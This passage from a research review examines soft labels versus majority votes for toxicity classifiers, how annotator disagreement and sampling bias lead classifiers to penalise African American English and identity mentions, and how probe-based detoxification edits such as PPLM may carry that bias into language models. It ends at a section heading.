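If the probe currently gives the great-story comment a probability of 0.30, the soft label produces a gradient of −0.14. A sampled vote produces −0.70 in 44% of draws and +0.30 in the other 56%, which also averages −0.14. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) proves the same result for any number of classes. Sampling only adds variance, which is $s_i(1-s_i)$ for a yes-or-no label. This variance is largest when the votes split evenly and zero when they are unanimous.

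Soft labels therefore give outvoted annotators no special protection, because on average they have the same effect as showing the classifier one vote at a time. With the 33 dissenting votes included, even a perfectly trained classifier would give the great-story comment a probability of 0.44, and a developer who counts comments as toxic from 0.5 upward would still record "not toxic".

### Results on images, inference and politeness

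Much of the recent work builds on an experiment with photographs. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 judgments of 10,000 tiny images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten categories such as cat, deer and truck. About 51 people judged each image. They trained eight kinds of image classifier, once on soft labels and once on the usual single labels. Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a less similar collection. The soft-label classifiers were also far less confident when they were wrong, and only slightly less confident when they were right. Training on sampled votes worked about as well as training on soft labels, as expected from the gradients.

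*A Case for Soft Loss Functions* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2020) found similar benefits in several other tasks. Their later survey, *Learning from Disagreement*, found that soft labels did best on large datasets with many judgments per item from good annotators. On other datasets, combining soft labels with "gold" labels, which researchers treat as correct, generally gave the best accuracy. The ranking of methods also depended heavily on how the researchers scored them.

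A blurry photograph of a frog has a right answer, and people's hesitation helps a classifier learn which images are hard to recognize. There is no comparable answer to check offensiveness labels against, so we can infer little about disputed comments from the accuracy gains on photographs.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) included two language tasks. In one, about 100 annotators per item judged whether one sentence follows from another. The other used POPQUORN's politeness ratings, with 6.7 annotators per email. The researchers kept a pretrained model's weights fixed and trained only a small network on top, so their setup is the closest to a probe among these studies. They measured how far the classifier's probabilities were from the annotators' shares with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match.

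| Task | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Divergence, hard labels | Divergence, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| Politeness of emails | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| Hard-to-recognize images | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Accuracy improved by a statistically significant amount only on the first task, while the divergence fell significantly on all three. The paper reports an average fall of 32%, but these figures give an average of about 20%, with 32% only for the images. Soft labels also made the classifiers more uncertain about items on which people disagreed. On the first task, the correlation between the classifier's uncertainty and people's uncertainty rose from 0.130 to only 0.284.

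Singh and colleagues argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their labels is the correct target, not a noisy estimate of one. That is reasonable with 100 annotators but hard to accept with seven. If 44% of a large population would call a comment toxic, the share among seven people chosen at random typically differs from that figure by about 19 percentage points.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested the effect of scarce votes, using Peterson and colleagues' images. They measured the negative log-likelihood of the annotators' votes, which is lower when a classifier gives higher probabilities to the labels people chose. With all the votes available, training on soft labels gave 0.51, a geometric mean probability of 60% for an actual vote. Training on the majority vote gave 0.73, or 48%. Label smoothing, which makes every label slightly less certain without using the votes,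 gave 0.63, so most of the improvement came from the votes.

Sampled votes also reached 0.51. But when the researchers kept only five or ten votes per image, sampling did better than soft labels (0.56 against 0.59 with five votes, and 0.55 against 0.58 with ten). Three ways of training on single votes beat soft labels at all four numbers of votes tested. With only five training runs per setting, none of these 12 differences could pass a strict correction for multiple comparisons, but their consistency suggests that the advantage is real.

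The methods have the same average gradient, so the difference must come from the path that training takes. Sampling led the network to solutions that were less sensitive to small changes in its weights, which may have kept it from overfitting to the noise in five votes. I expect a much smaller benefit for a linear probe, because its loss normally has a single lowest point and both methods should end up near it if training runs long enough.

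### The HateXplain experiment

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports the most direct test on offensive language. It used HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts, each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal by three crowdworkers. The crowdworkers disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts.

The researchers trained three versions of BERT, an early language model from Google. The first learned from majority labels. The second learned from soft labels, so a 2–1 split between "hate speech" and "offensive" became 0.67 and 0.33. The third had a separate output for each of the 106 annotators who had labeled at least 50 training posts, and the researchers averaged these outputs to get a prediction.

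| Measure on the test posts | Majority labels | Soft labels | One output per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Accuracy, unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Gap between unanimous and disputed posts | 22.2 points | 22.5 points | 28.1 points |
| Accuracy, posts disputed only between hate speech and offensive | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
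| Accuracy, disputed posts with the majority label "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Predictions that match an outvoted annotator, disputed posts | 29.1% | 30.8% | 30.7% |
| Confidence when wrong at the hate/offensive boundary | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

Soft labels did not significantly improve accuracy on any group of disputed posts, but they made the model less confident in its errors on posts at the boundary between hate speech and offensive language. The separate outputs lowered this confidence further but also reduced accuracy, especially on offensive posts. Muhumuza and colleagues point out that averaging 106 outputs merges the annotators' views again, so the poor result doesn't show that the individual outputs failed to learn them.

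They conclude that the problem lies in how people collect labels and that changes to training can't solve it. The experiment doesn't show this, because they scored accuracy against the majority label even on disputed posts. A prediction that agreed with the outvoted annotator counted as an error, so a method that preserved minority judgments in its decisions would have scored lower.

Part of the gap is also unavoidable. Suppose a share $p$ of all possible annotators, more than half, would call a post hate speech, and the rest would call it offensive. If three random annotators split 2–1, the probability that "hate speech" wins is

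$$\frac{3p^2(1-p)}{3p^2(1-p) + 3p(1-p)^2} = p$$

A classifier with perfect information about the whole population's judgments would score 58% on disputed posts with $p = 0.58$. Classifiers trained on majority labels and on soft labels both scored about 58% on disputed posts. Nobody knows $p$ for the real posts, so the best possible score could be higher, but even a perfect classifier would do worse on disputed posts than on unanimous ones.

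The share of predictions that match an outvoted annotator measures more directly whether minority judgments are preserved. Soft labels raised this share by 1.7 percentage points, or about 16 of the 950 disputed test posts. The paper describes the remaining 70% of predictions as agreeing with the majority, which is inconsistent with an accuracy of 58%. If both figures cover the same posts, about one prediction in eight matched none of the three annotators.

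Muhumuza and colleagues also argue that the disagreement reflects different thresholds for hate speech. On 405 of the disputed test posts (42.6%), annotators were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive". Annotators disagreed on 67.9% of posts with the majority label "offensive", compared with 50.5% of hate speech posts and 35.5% of normal posts. A significance test confirms that these three rates differ, but it doesn't show whether 42.6% is higher than expected. "Offensive" is also the middle category, so annotators can disagree with it by choosing either a milder or a harsher label.

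The words that annotators highlighted to justify their labels are better evidence. For each pair of annotators, the researchers divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number that at least one had highlighted. Among the boundary posts, this overlap averaged 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some pairs highlighted the same words but disagreed about the label.

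This makes careless reading a less likely explanation, but the instructions may still have been unclear, since two people can point to the same slur and disagree about what "hate speech" covers. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates what annotators believe the right label is from how reliably they express that belief. A soft label mixes the two, and a 2–1 split among three annotators isn't enough to separate them. HateXplain also has no demographic data about its annotators, so the "minority values" in the paper's title are those of outvoted annotators, who may or may not belong to the groups that the posts attack.

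### Uncertainty on disputed and unanimous texts

Lower confidence is most useful if it is concentrated on disputed texts. Muhumuza and colleagues report confidence only for errors at the boundary, so we can't tell from their figures whether it also fell on posts everyone agreed about. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) measured confidence on both kinds of text, using 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether the comments in that dialect were sexist, and they disagreed on 34.1% of them.

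The researchers trained two Arabic language models on hard labels, soft labels or individual annotators' labels. Using soft or individual labels instead of hard labels did not clearly change how well the models predicted the majority label in any of 16 comparisons. The models' estimates of the share of "sexist" votes were off by an average of 25 percentage points with hard labels and 24 with soft labels.

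This small average change combines two larger changes in opposite directions. Soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators on disputed comments in seven of eight comparisons, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six. Bazaid and Zubiaga suggest that soft labels mostly pushed predictions toward the middle of the scale, whether or not people disagreed. In the most extreme case, a soft-label model treated 56% of the Egyptian comments as disputed, when only 25% were.

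They also measured how often a disputed comment got a more uncertain prediction than a unanimous one. Chance would give 50%. The soft-label models scored 60% to 66%, and a simple word-frequency classifier scored 59% to 60%. Each dialect had only three annotators, so one changed vote could turn a unanimous comment into a disputed one, which limits how well any model could do.

*The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, reports that language models become less certain as annotators disagree more, but that the models' judgments consistently fit some demographic groups worse than others. An output of 0.5 can show that people disagree, but it doesn't show who holds which view.

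Some training methods keep the majority's decision and record the dissent in the confidence score. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) train a language model to give a label, a reason and a confidence score for tasks that include detecting offensive language. The target label is the majority's, and the model gets a higher reward when its confidence matches the share of annotators who chose each label. In an earlier training stage, each text's weight in learning the label is the share of annotators in the majority minus 0.5, plus a small constant. Ignoring that constant, the great-story comment would count about an eighth as much as a unanimous one.

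Other studies found clearer gains. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) concerns arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. Annotators disagreed most about the implicit cases, which majority vote tended to label as containing no such argument. Soft labels raised the share of implicit cases the model found from 0.608 to 0.706. The training objective also changed, so the soft labels may not explain the whole gain, but the result makes sense for a category that often receives some votes and rarely wins the majority. The less common kinds of sexism that Pandya and colleagues studied may be similar, so soft labels could help an edit that needs a separate direction for each kind.

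Muscato, Bushipaka and colleagues (2025), in *Embracing Diversity*, report higher accuracy when classifying whether news documents support or oppose a claim. Their better model improved from 56.1% to 60.4%, but that is a difference of only six documents in a test set of 139. They also removed every document on which all three annotators chose different labels, which excluded the strongest disagreements.

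### Calibration and direction

A classifier is well calibrated to its annotators if, among the comments it gives a probability of 0.44, about 44% of votes are "toxic". Better calibration helps a moderator who reads the probabilities, but many edits are made without them.

If a binary probe assigns a hidden state a 0.710 probability of being toxic, multiplying the probe's weight vector $w$ and constant term by 0.68 lowers that probability to 0.648. Soft labels produced the same fall in confidence on HateXplain. But this scaling doesn't change the direction of $w$. An edit that subtracts $\alpha w$ becomes weaker, and the developer can restore its strength by increasing $\alpha$.

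Some methods remove even this difference. The steering method in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) rescales the probe's weights $w$ to length 1 and takes its strength from the distance between the two classes' average hidden states along that direction:

$$v = \Delta\mu\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Multiplying $w$ by 0.68 leaves $v$ unchanged. If soft labels only made a probe less confident, this method would produce an identical edit.

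Conversely, the direction can change while every decision stays the same. In the example of two groups who disagree about harmless comments in AAE, when the stricter group had 70% of the votes, majority-vote labels gave a direction 45 degrees from pure hostility, compared with 28 degrees for soft labels. A least-squares probe gives the disputed comments a score of 0.75 when trained on the majority labels and 0.525 when trained on the soft labels. At a threshold of 0.5, both probes classify these comments as toxic and agree on every other comment, so their accuracy is identical. Yet the edit based on soft labels pushes much less strongly against AAE.

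The HateXplain experiment, in which accuracy stayed the same and confidence fell, therefore doesn't show whether soft labels would change an edit. A direct test would be to train two probes on the same hidden states, one with each kind of label, then measure the angle between the probes and compare the edited models' outputs. None of the soft-label studies described here ran this test, although the vote shares in Civil Comments would make it easy.

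Calibration does matter when a probe's probability controls the strength of the edit, as in the adaptive steering of Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues. If their gate learned the annotators' shares perfectly, text like the great-story comment would receive 44% of the full edit under soft labels and almost none under hard labels. Text that 60% of annotators consider toxic would receive 60% of the full edit under soft labels and nearly all of it under hard labels. Soft labels would strengthen the edit when a minority considers the text toxic and weaken it when a minority considers the text acceptable. A gate that switches the edit fully on at 0.5 would treat each text the same way under soft labels as under majority vote.

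A real gate would be less accurate. If it behaved like Bazaid and Zubiaga's soft-label models, its values would shift toward the middle of their range, so the edit would partly affect harmless text and act too weakly on clear abuse.

Current practice often reduces graded scores to binary labels before training. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) used an automatic classifier to score each response from 0 to 1, labelled every response that scored 0.5 or higher as toxic, and trained its probes on those labels. A response that scored 0.51 therefore counted the same as one that scored 0.99.

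### Prejudices in proportion to votes

*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) warns that reducing votes to a single label favours whichever group dominates the annotator pool, and lists soft-label training as one alternative. But the dominant group still supplies most of the votes in a soft label. As in the two-group example, soft labels weaken a majority's prejudice without removing it, and they keep some of a minority's prejudice that a majority vote would discard.

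Soft labels also can't represent people who weren't asked. If a group makes up 5% of a large annotator pool and nine random people judge each comment, 63% of comments receive no vote from that group. Across the collection, the group still has only 5% of the influence, even on comments about its own members. Giving it more influence would require recruiting more annotators from the group or weighting their votes more heavily.

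## Why do toxicity labels fall more heavily on some speakers?

Giving a group's votes more weight can correct only problems that come from the voting. Harmless speech can also become associated with toxicity through the choice of texts to label, even if annotators label every text correctly.

Annotation bias occurs when annotators misjudge harmless text, for example because they don't know a dialect or don't recognise a friendly use of a former slur. Sampling bias occurs when a dataset contains many hostile texts with some feature and few harmless ones. Both affect an edit in the same way. Suppose one axis of the hidden state is 1 when a text has feature $f$ and 0 otherwise. Along this axis, the difference of means is

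$$d_f = P(f \mid \text{toxic}) - P(f \mid \text{not toxic})$$

Either bias raises this number, so the number alone isn't enough to tell which one was responsible. But annotation bias calls for better labels, while sampling bias calls for more harmless texts with the feature.

### Identity mentions

Early versions of Jigsaw's classifier for Wikipedia talk pages gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" here is an identity mention, a word that names a social group, whatever the tone of the text. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) traced the problem to the 127,820 training comments, where "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

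The last column of the table is calculated from their figures, assuming that 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in their test set. It is approximate because the published shares are rounded.

| Word | Share of toxic comments with the word | Share of all comments with the word | Comments with the word that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
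| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |

Most comments containing "gay" on these pages were toxic, because people used the word as an insult more often than they discussed gay people. The word can therefore predict toxicity even if every label is correct. This may also explain why the words closest to DAPI's identity-attack probe were the names of groups.

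Dixon and colleagues kept the existing labels and added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words. They assumed these passages were harmless, and a check of 1,000 found that 99.5% were. They then tested the classifier on 77,000 artificial sentences that paired identity words with friendly or hostile templates. Differences between identity words in the false-positive rate (the share of harmless texts classified as toxic) shrank by 29%, while performance on ordinary comments hardly changed. Adding the same number of random passages made the differences slightly larger, so the improvement came from the harmless mentions.

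### African American English on Twitter

African American English (AAE) is a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans speak. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined AAE in two widely used collections of tweets. The Davidson collection has 24,783 tweets, each with at least three annotators, and the Founta collection has 99,996 tweets with five annotators each. Neither records dialect, so the researchers estimated it with a statistical model of which words are typical of which groups, built from 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data.

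The estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English (AAE) correlated with the label "offensive" in the Davidson collection (0.42) and with "abusive" in the Founta collection (0.35). Classifiers trained on these labels showed the same pattern. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the Davidson classifier marked 46.3% of the AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of tweets in white-aligned English, the dialect model's category for language typical of white Americans. The corresponding rates for "abusive" with the Founta classifier were 26.0% and 4.5%.

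The Davidson figures are based on few AAE tweets labelled harmless. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) split the data in the same way in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* and found that annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets in the test set toxic, leaving only 49 not labelled toxic. The share labelled toxic in the Founta collection was 71%.

Thomas Davidson, who led the creation of the collection that bears his name, also tested it for bias. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained simple word-based classifiers on five Twitter datasets: the two collections above, one that researchers had labelled for racism and sexism, one that feminist and anti-racist activists had labelled for the same things, and one labelled for harassment. They then compared the classifiers' output on 1.1 million tweets by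 users whose language was mostly "black-aligned" and 14.5 million by those whose language was mostly white-aligned.

In the table, a ratio above 1 means the classifier applied the label more often to black-aligned tweets. The last column covers only tweets containing the form of the n-word that ends in "-a", which many Black speakers use in a friendly way.

| Training data and label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio | Ratio with the reclaimed slur |
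|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' labels, sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Activists' labels, sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Davidson collection, offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Davidson collection, hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Harassment collection, harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Founta collection, abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Founta collection, hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 | 1.0 |

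The disparities mostly shrink when both groups use the same slur (last column), which suggests that word choice explains much of the difference. But the Davidson and Founta classifiers put more than 99% of tweets with this word into a toxic category, whichever group's language they used. Because the word is 15 times as common in black-aligned tweets, a classifier that penalises it equally everywhere still flags far more speech by Black users. An edit that gives the word a fixed penalty has the same problem.

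Sampling bias probably contributed to these results. The Davidson collection began with a Twitter search for terms from an online hate-speech lexicon, and some terms common in AAE appeared far more often than the others. The search therefore collected many AAE tweets containing words that annotators were likely to find offensive. Annotation bias may also have contributed. Davidson and colleagues note that 48% of the crowdworkers who labelled the Founta collection were in Venezuela, and that nobody had checked whether this affected the labels.

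### What annotators know and believe

To test annotators' judgment separately from the choice of texts, Sap and colleagues (2019) had people label the same 1,351 tweets under three conditions. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw its estimated dialect, with a note that dialect can hint at the author's race, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race. Five people labelled each tweet in each condition.

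When annotators saw only the tweet, they judged that AAE tweets could offend someone in 42.5% of their answers. This fell to 33.1% when they knew the dialect and to 30.1% when they considered race. The share who personally found the tweets offensive fell from 26.9% to 18.0% when they considered race, but knowing the dialect had no significant effect on it.

Sampling can't explain these changes, because the tweets were identical. But the experiment doesn't show which labels were right. Three-quarters of the annotators were White, and the researchers acknowledge that some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) also warns that hints about who wrote a tweet can reinforce annotators' implicit biases instead of suppressing them. If the dialect model is wrong, an annotator might excuse a real insult because of a false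 hint.

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked whether annotators' beliefs affect their labels. They had 641 people in the US rate five posts in African American English (AAE), five with anti-Black content and five with swearing. The participants also answered questions from the Modern Racism Scale, which measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities. People who scored higher on the scale rated the AAE posts as more racist, but the correlation was only 0.089, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Neither their scores nor whether they were Black or White was significantly associated with how offensive they found the AAE posts.

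In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Conservative annotators and those with traditionalist values rated AAE posts as more offensive, while the association with racist beliefs narrowly missed statistical significance. Racist attitudes are at most a small part of the explanation for the labels on AAE, although the paper's summary features them prominently. The five AAE posts in the larger study contained no swearing or slurs, so that study couldn't test reactions to the words behind many of the disputed labels. In the second study, annotators who were more conservative rated AAE posts containing the reclaimed slur as considerably more racist.

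Because there was no difference between Black and White annotators, hiring more Black annotators might not reduce the labelling of AAE as toxic, at least for posts like these. Choosing annotators who know the dialect, or telling annotators about it, would address the problem more directly.

### Dialect, word choice and topic

Nearly all the figures for AAE depend on the same dialect model, which classifies text by its words and doesn't identify the speaker. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) had three native speakers of AAE check web texts that the model had classified as AAE. They found features of AAE in 45% of the texts the model had given a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the errors were lists of search terms or artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. The model was trained on tweets and may work better on them, but it evidently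 responds to topic as well as dialect.

This risks circularity. If the dialect model treats certain swear words as signs of AAE and annotators treat the same words as signs of toxicity, the two measures will correlate even if annotators respond to nothing else about the dialect. Sap and colleagues' 2019 study provides a partial check because it also used tweets by people who had reported their own race. The Davidson classifier gave tweets by African Americans an average probability of 20.0% of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for tweets by White people. When tweets were grouped by the model's dialect estimates instead, the averages were 38.7% and 18.5%. The gap remains but is smaller with self-reported race, partly because many African Americans tweet in standard English. Both comparisons assume that the groups' tweets are equally toxic on average.

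Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tested word choice by replacing the swear words in about 6,000 AAE tweets with milder words of similar meaning. This reduced the share of tweets that their classifiers put into a toxic category by roughly 20 to 30%. Four kinds of AAE grammar made little difference. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, broadly confirmed the effect of swear words but found that its size depended on how they chose the replacements.

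Word choice matters, but people can still disagree about whether the labels are fair. In AAE, "ass" often adds emphasis without insulting anyone. In a 2019 example, Perspective API gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%. Someone who considers all swearing toxic would accept much of that gap, while someone who judges by meaning would call it an error. Jigsaw defines toxicity by whether a comment would drive people out of a discussion, which allows both views because it doesn't specify which people.

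### Attempts to repair the data

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), Zhou, Sap and colleagues tried to remove the association between AAE and toxicity from classifiers trained on the Founta collection. One method discouraged the classifier from relying on dialect during training. Others kept only a third of the data, such as the tweets that were hardest for a model to classify.

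They also tried changing the labels. They took AAE tweets labelled toxic and used GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to rewrite them in white-aligned English. If a classifier then classified the rewritten tweet as harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% of them on average.

The first column of results gives false positives on AAE tweets in the Founta collection. The other columns show how often each classifier flagged tweets by people who reported their own race.

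| Method | False positives, AAE tweets | Flagged, Black authors | Flagged, White authors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.74 |
| Training against reliance on dialect | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 1.67 |
| Random third of the data | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% | 1.60 |
| Hardest third of the data | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 1.84 |
| Relabelled AAE tweets | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 1.53 |

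Relabelling worked best, but it left most of the disparity. Training on the hardest third of the examples lowered false positives on African American English (AAE) almost as much, yet slightly widened the relative gap between Black and White authors. A method can therefore appear to reduce bias when measured by estimated dialect without reducing it for actual speakers. The false-positive figures also treat the original annotators' labels as correct, so they exclude harmless AAE tweets that those annotators labelled toxic.

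The relabelling applied to AAE the standard that the classifier had learned from the original annotators, without adding any judgments from AAE speakers. Some of GPT-3's rewrites also removed swearing, so dialect wasn't the only thing that changed. Zhou and colleagues present the relabelling as a demonstration and warn against using it in practice.

Xia and colleagues used a method closer to concept erasure, training a classifier to detect toxicity while making its internal representation less useful for predicting dialect. On AAE tweets in the Founta collection, the false-positive rate for abusive language fell from 20.9% to 17.7%. In the Davidson collection, where almost every AAE tweet had a toxic label, it rose from 38.3% to 42.6%, though this test used very few tweets. With so few harmless AAE examples, a classifier has little data for learning to distinguish the dialect from toxicity.

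### Classifiers in 2025 and 2026

The pattern persists in a classifier trained on the Wikipedia contest file, the source of many toxicity probes. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran this classifier, toxic-bert, on 10,000 tweets that the dialect model classified as AAE and 10,000 that it classified as white-aligned. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for the AAE tweets and 0.148 for the others. For "identity hate", the averages were 0.046 and 0.005. The median toxicity score for the AAE tweets was only about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets produced most of the gap. Ghimire assumed that all the tweets were harmless and didn't control for swearing, so the gap may reflect a penalty on dialect, on particular words, or both. Toxic-bert is also old, and its developers now recommend a successor.

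Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters that developers use to select training text for language models, including toxicity filters. Most were more likely to keep white-aligned English than African American English, especially in social media posts and song lyrics.

The evidence on current moderation systems is less direct. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems in eleven languages, including two recent guard models (language models that screen text for harmful content). The test cases paired hateful sentences with harmless ones that looked similar. For example, "queer" appears both in an attack and in "We fought hard for queer rights". The systems did worse than native speakers in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages but remained near chance in Arabic and in Hindi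 written in the Latin alphabet.

Current systems therefore still rely too much on a text's surface form. But Sabadin and colleagues compared languages and did not test AAE separately, so their results don't show how heavily the newest models penalize AAE.

### Offence that the majority misses

Labels can also be too lenient toward speech that harms a group. In the larger *Annotators with Attitudes* study, people who scored higher on the racism scale rated anti-Black posts, such as "Where is white history month?", as much less racist. The correlation was −0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation. The study's evidence about AAE is far weaker, so annotators' racial attitudes seem to affect labels mainly by lowering the racism ratings of anti-Black posts.

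Black annotators rated the same posts only slightly more offensive than White annotators did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), and they also gave higher offensiveness ratings on average in POPQUORN. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reports that Gold and Zesch found women more likely than men to label posts about gender as sexist. But the African American annotators whom Goyal and colleagues recruited were sometimes more lenient than the control group, so members of a targeted group aren't always stricter.

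Majority vote makes this error worse when few annotators recognise an insult. In the larger study, 13% of participants were Black. If the same share of a large pool would recognise an insult, fewer than 2% of random five-person panels would have a majority that recognises it.

Classifiers trained on such labels can show the same leniency. In their 2019 study, Sap and colleagues found that the Davidson classifier missed 7.9% of the white-aligned tweets that annotators considered offensive or hateful, but only 1.1% of the AAE ones. Their later study compared Perspective API's scores for anti-Black posts with different annotators' ratings of how racist the posts were. The scores correlated at 0.29 with the ratings of people who scored high on the racism scale and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The researchers conclude that Perspective API underestimates the toxicity of these posts,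 but the difference between the two correlations narrowly missed significance, and a correlation compares how posts are ranked, not how high their scores are.

Raising the threshold for labeling text "toxic" reduces false positives in African American English (AAE) but also lets through more insults aimed at its speakers. Sabadin and colleagues found that if researchers report only false positives, the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated, because a system that flags almost nothing in that language produces few false positives.

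When annotators miss an insult, the edit is built with it as an example of acceptable text. If a coded phrase is less common in comments labelled toxic than in the rest, $d_f$ is negative, and subtracting the difference of means pushes the hidden state slightly toward the phrase.

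## Do edits carry a bias against particular speakers into the model?

A biased classifier flags harmless comments. An edit built from the same labels could also make the model worse at reading and writing the language of the people who wrote those comments. Two studies from 2021 found this effect in older detoxification methods, and there are mathematical reasons to expect it from linear edits. No published experiment appears to have measured it in a recent probe-derived edit.

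### Four methods on GPT-2

Xu and colleagues came closest to directly testing whether edits carry a bias against particular speakers into the model. They dropped many disputed comments from Civil Comments, then used the rest to detoxify GPT-2 medium in four ways, including DAPT, filtering and GeDi. DAPT continued the model's training on non-toxic comments. Filtering generated ten continuations and kept the one that a classifier scored as least toxic. GeDi combined the model's word probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on non-toxic text.

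The remaining method, PPLM (short for "plug and play language models"), is the nearest to a probe-derived edit. It trains a classifier on the model's hidden states and, as the model writes, repeatedly shifts those states to lower the predicted toxicity. If the classifier is linear, with $P(\text{toxic}) = \sigma(w \cdot h)$, the shift that raises the probability of "not toxic" fastest is

$$\nabla_h \log\big(1 - \sigma(w \cdot h)\big) = -\,\sigma(w \cdot h)\, w$$

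Each step then subtracts a multiple of the probe's direction, and the multiple grows with the predicted toxicity. The gated steering of Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues works similarly, but PPLM applies the gradient to states the model has stored for earlier words and limits how far the model's predictions can move.

Xu and colleagues measured perplexity on non-toxic tweets in African American English and on versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English. They also collected 1,000 non-toxic tweets with identity mentions. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the white-aligned tweets, which means the model gave the actual next word about half its earlier probability on average. On the tweets with identity mentions, PPLM multiplied perplexity by 4.3, and the average probability fell to less than a quarter of its earlier value.

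The identity words alone can't account for this gap. In a tweet of 25 tokens (words or parts of words), a single word could produce the gap only by becoming about 60 million times less likely, so PPLM must also have disrupted the model's predictions for the words around it. Some of the gap may come from the choice of tweets, because the tweets with identity mentions had no matched versions without those mentions.

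Perplexity also rose disproportionately on AAE, and stronger detoxification widened the difference. Unedited GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the AAE tweets as on the white-aligned ones. As the researchers increased GeDi's strength, the ratio climbed to almost 400. That ratio is weak evidence about a usable model, because perplexity was nearly infinite at GeDi's default strength, so the researchers used a hundredth of that strength in their main comparison.

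Crowdworkers noticed a difference too. The researchers gave each model the first halves of 50 AAE tweets and 50 white-aligned tweets, and the crowdworkers compared its continuations with those of unedited GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but the continuations of AAE tweets were worse than those of white-aligned tweets in topic, fluency and style, especially topic. Crowdworkers preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic only half as often with AAE prompts as with white-aligned ones. Some of these judgments may be wrong, since a crowdworker who doesn't know AAE could mistake a good AAE continuation for a clumsy one.

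The test probably understated the damage because the researchers used Perspective API to select non-toxic tweets. This excluded harmless AAE tweets that Perspective scores as toxic, such as those with a reclaimed slur, and a detoxified model would probably have handled those worst.

The researchers attribute the damage to the labels, which associate AAE and identity mentions with toxicity. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the labels. GPT-2 already predicted AAE poorly, and any disturbance might hurt a model most where it is weakest. Running PPLM with a classifier trained on shuffled labels would have shown how much of the damage comes from disturbance alone.

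### A model trained on filtered text

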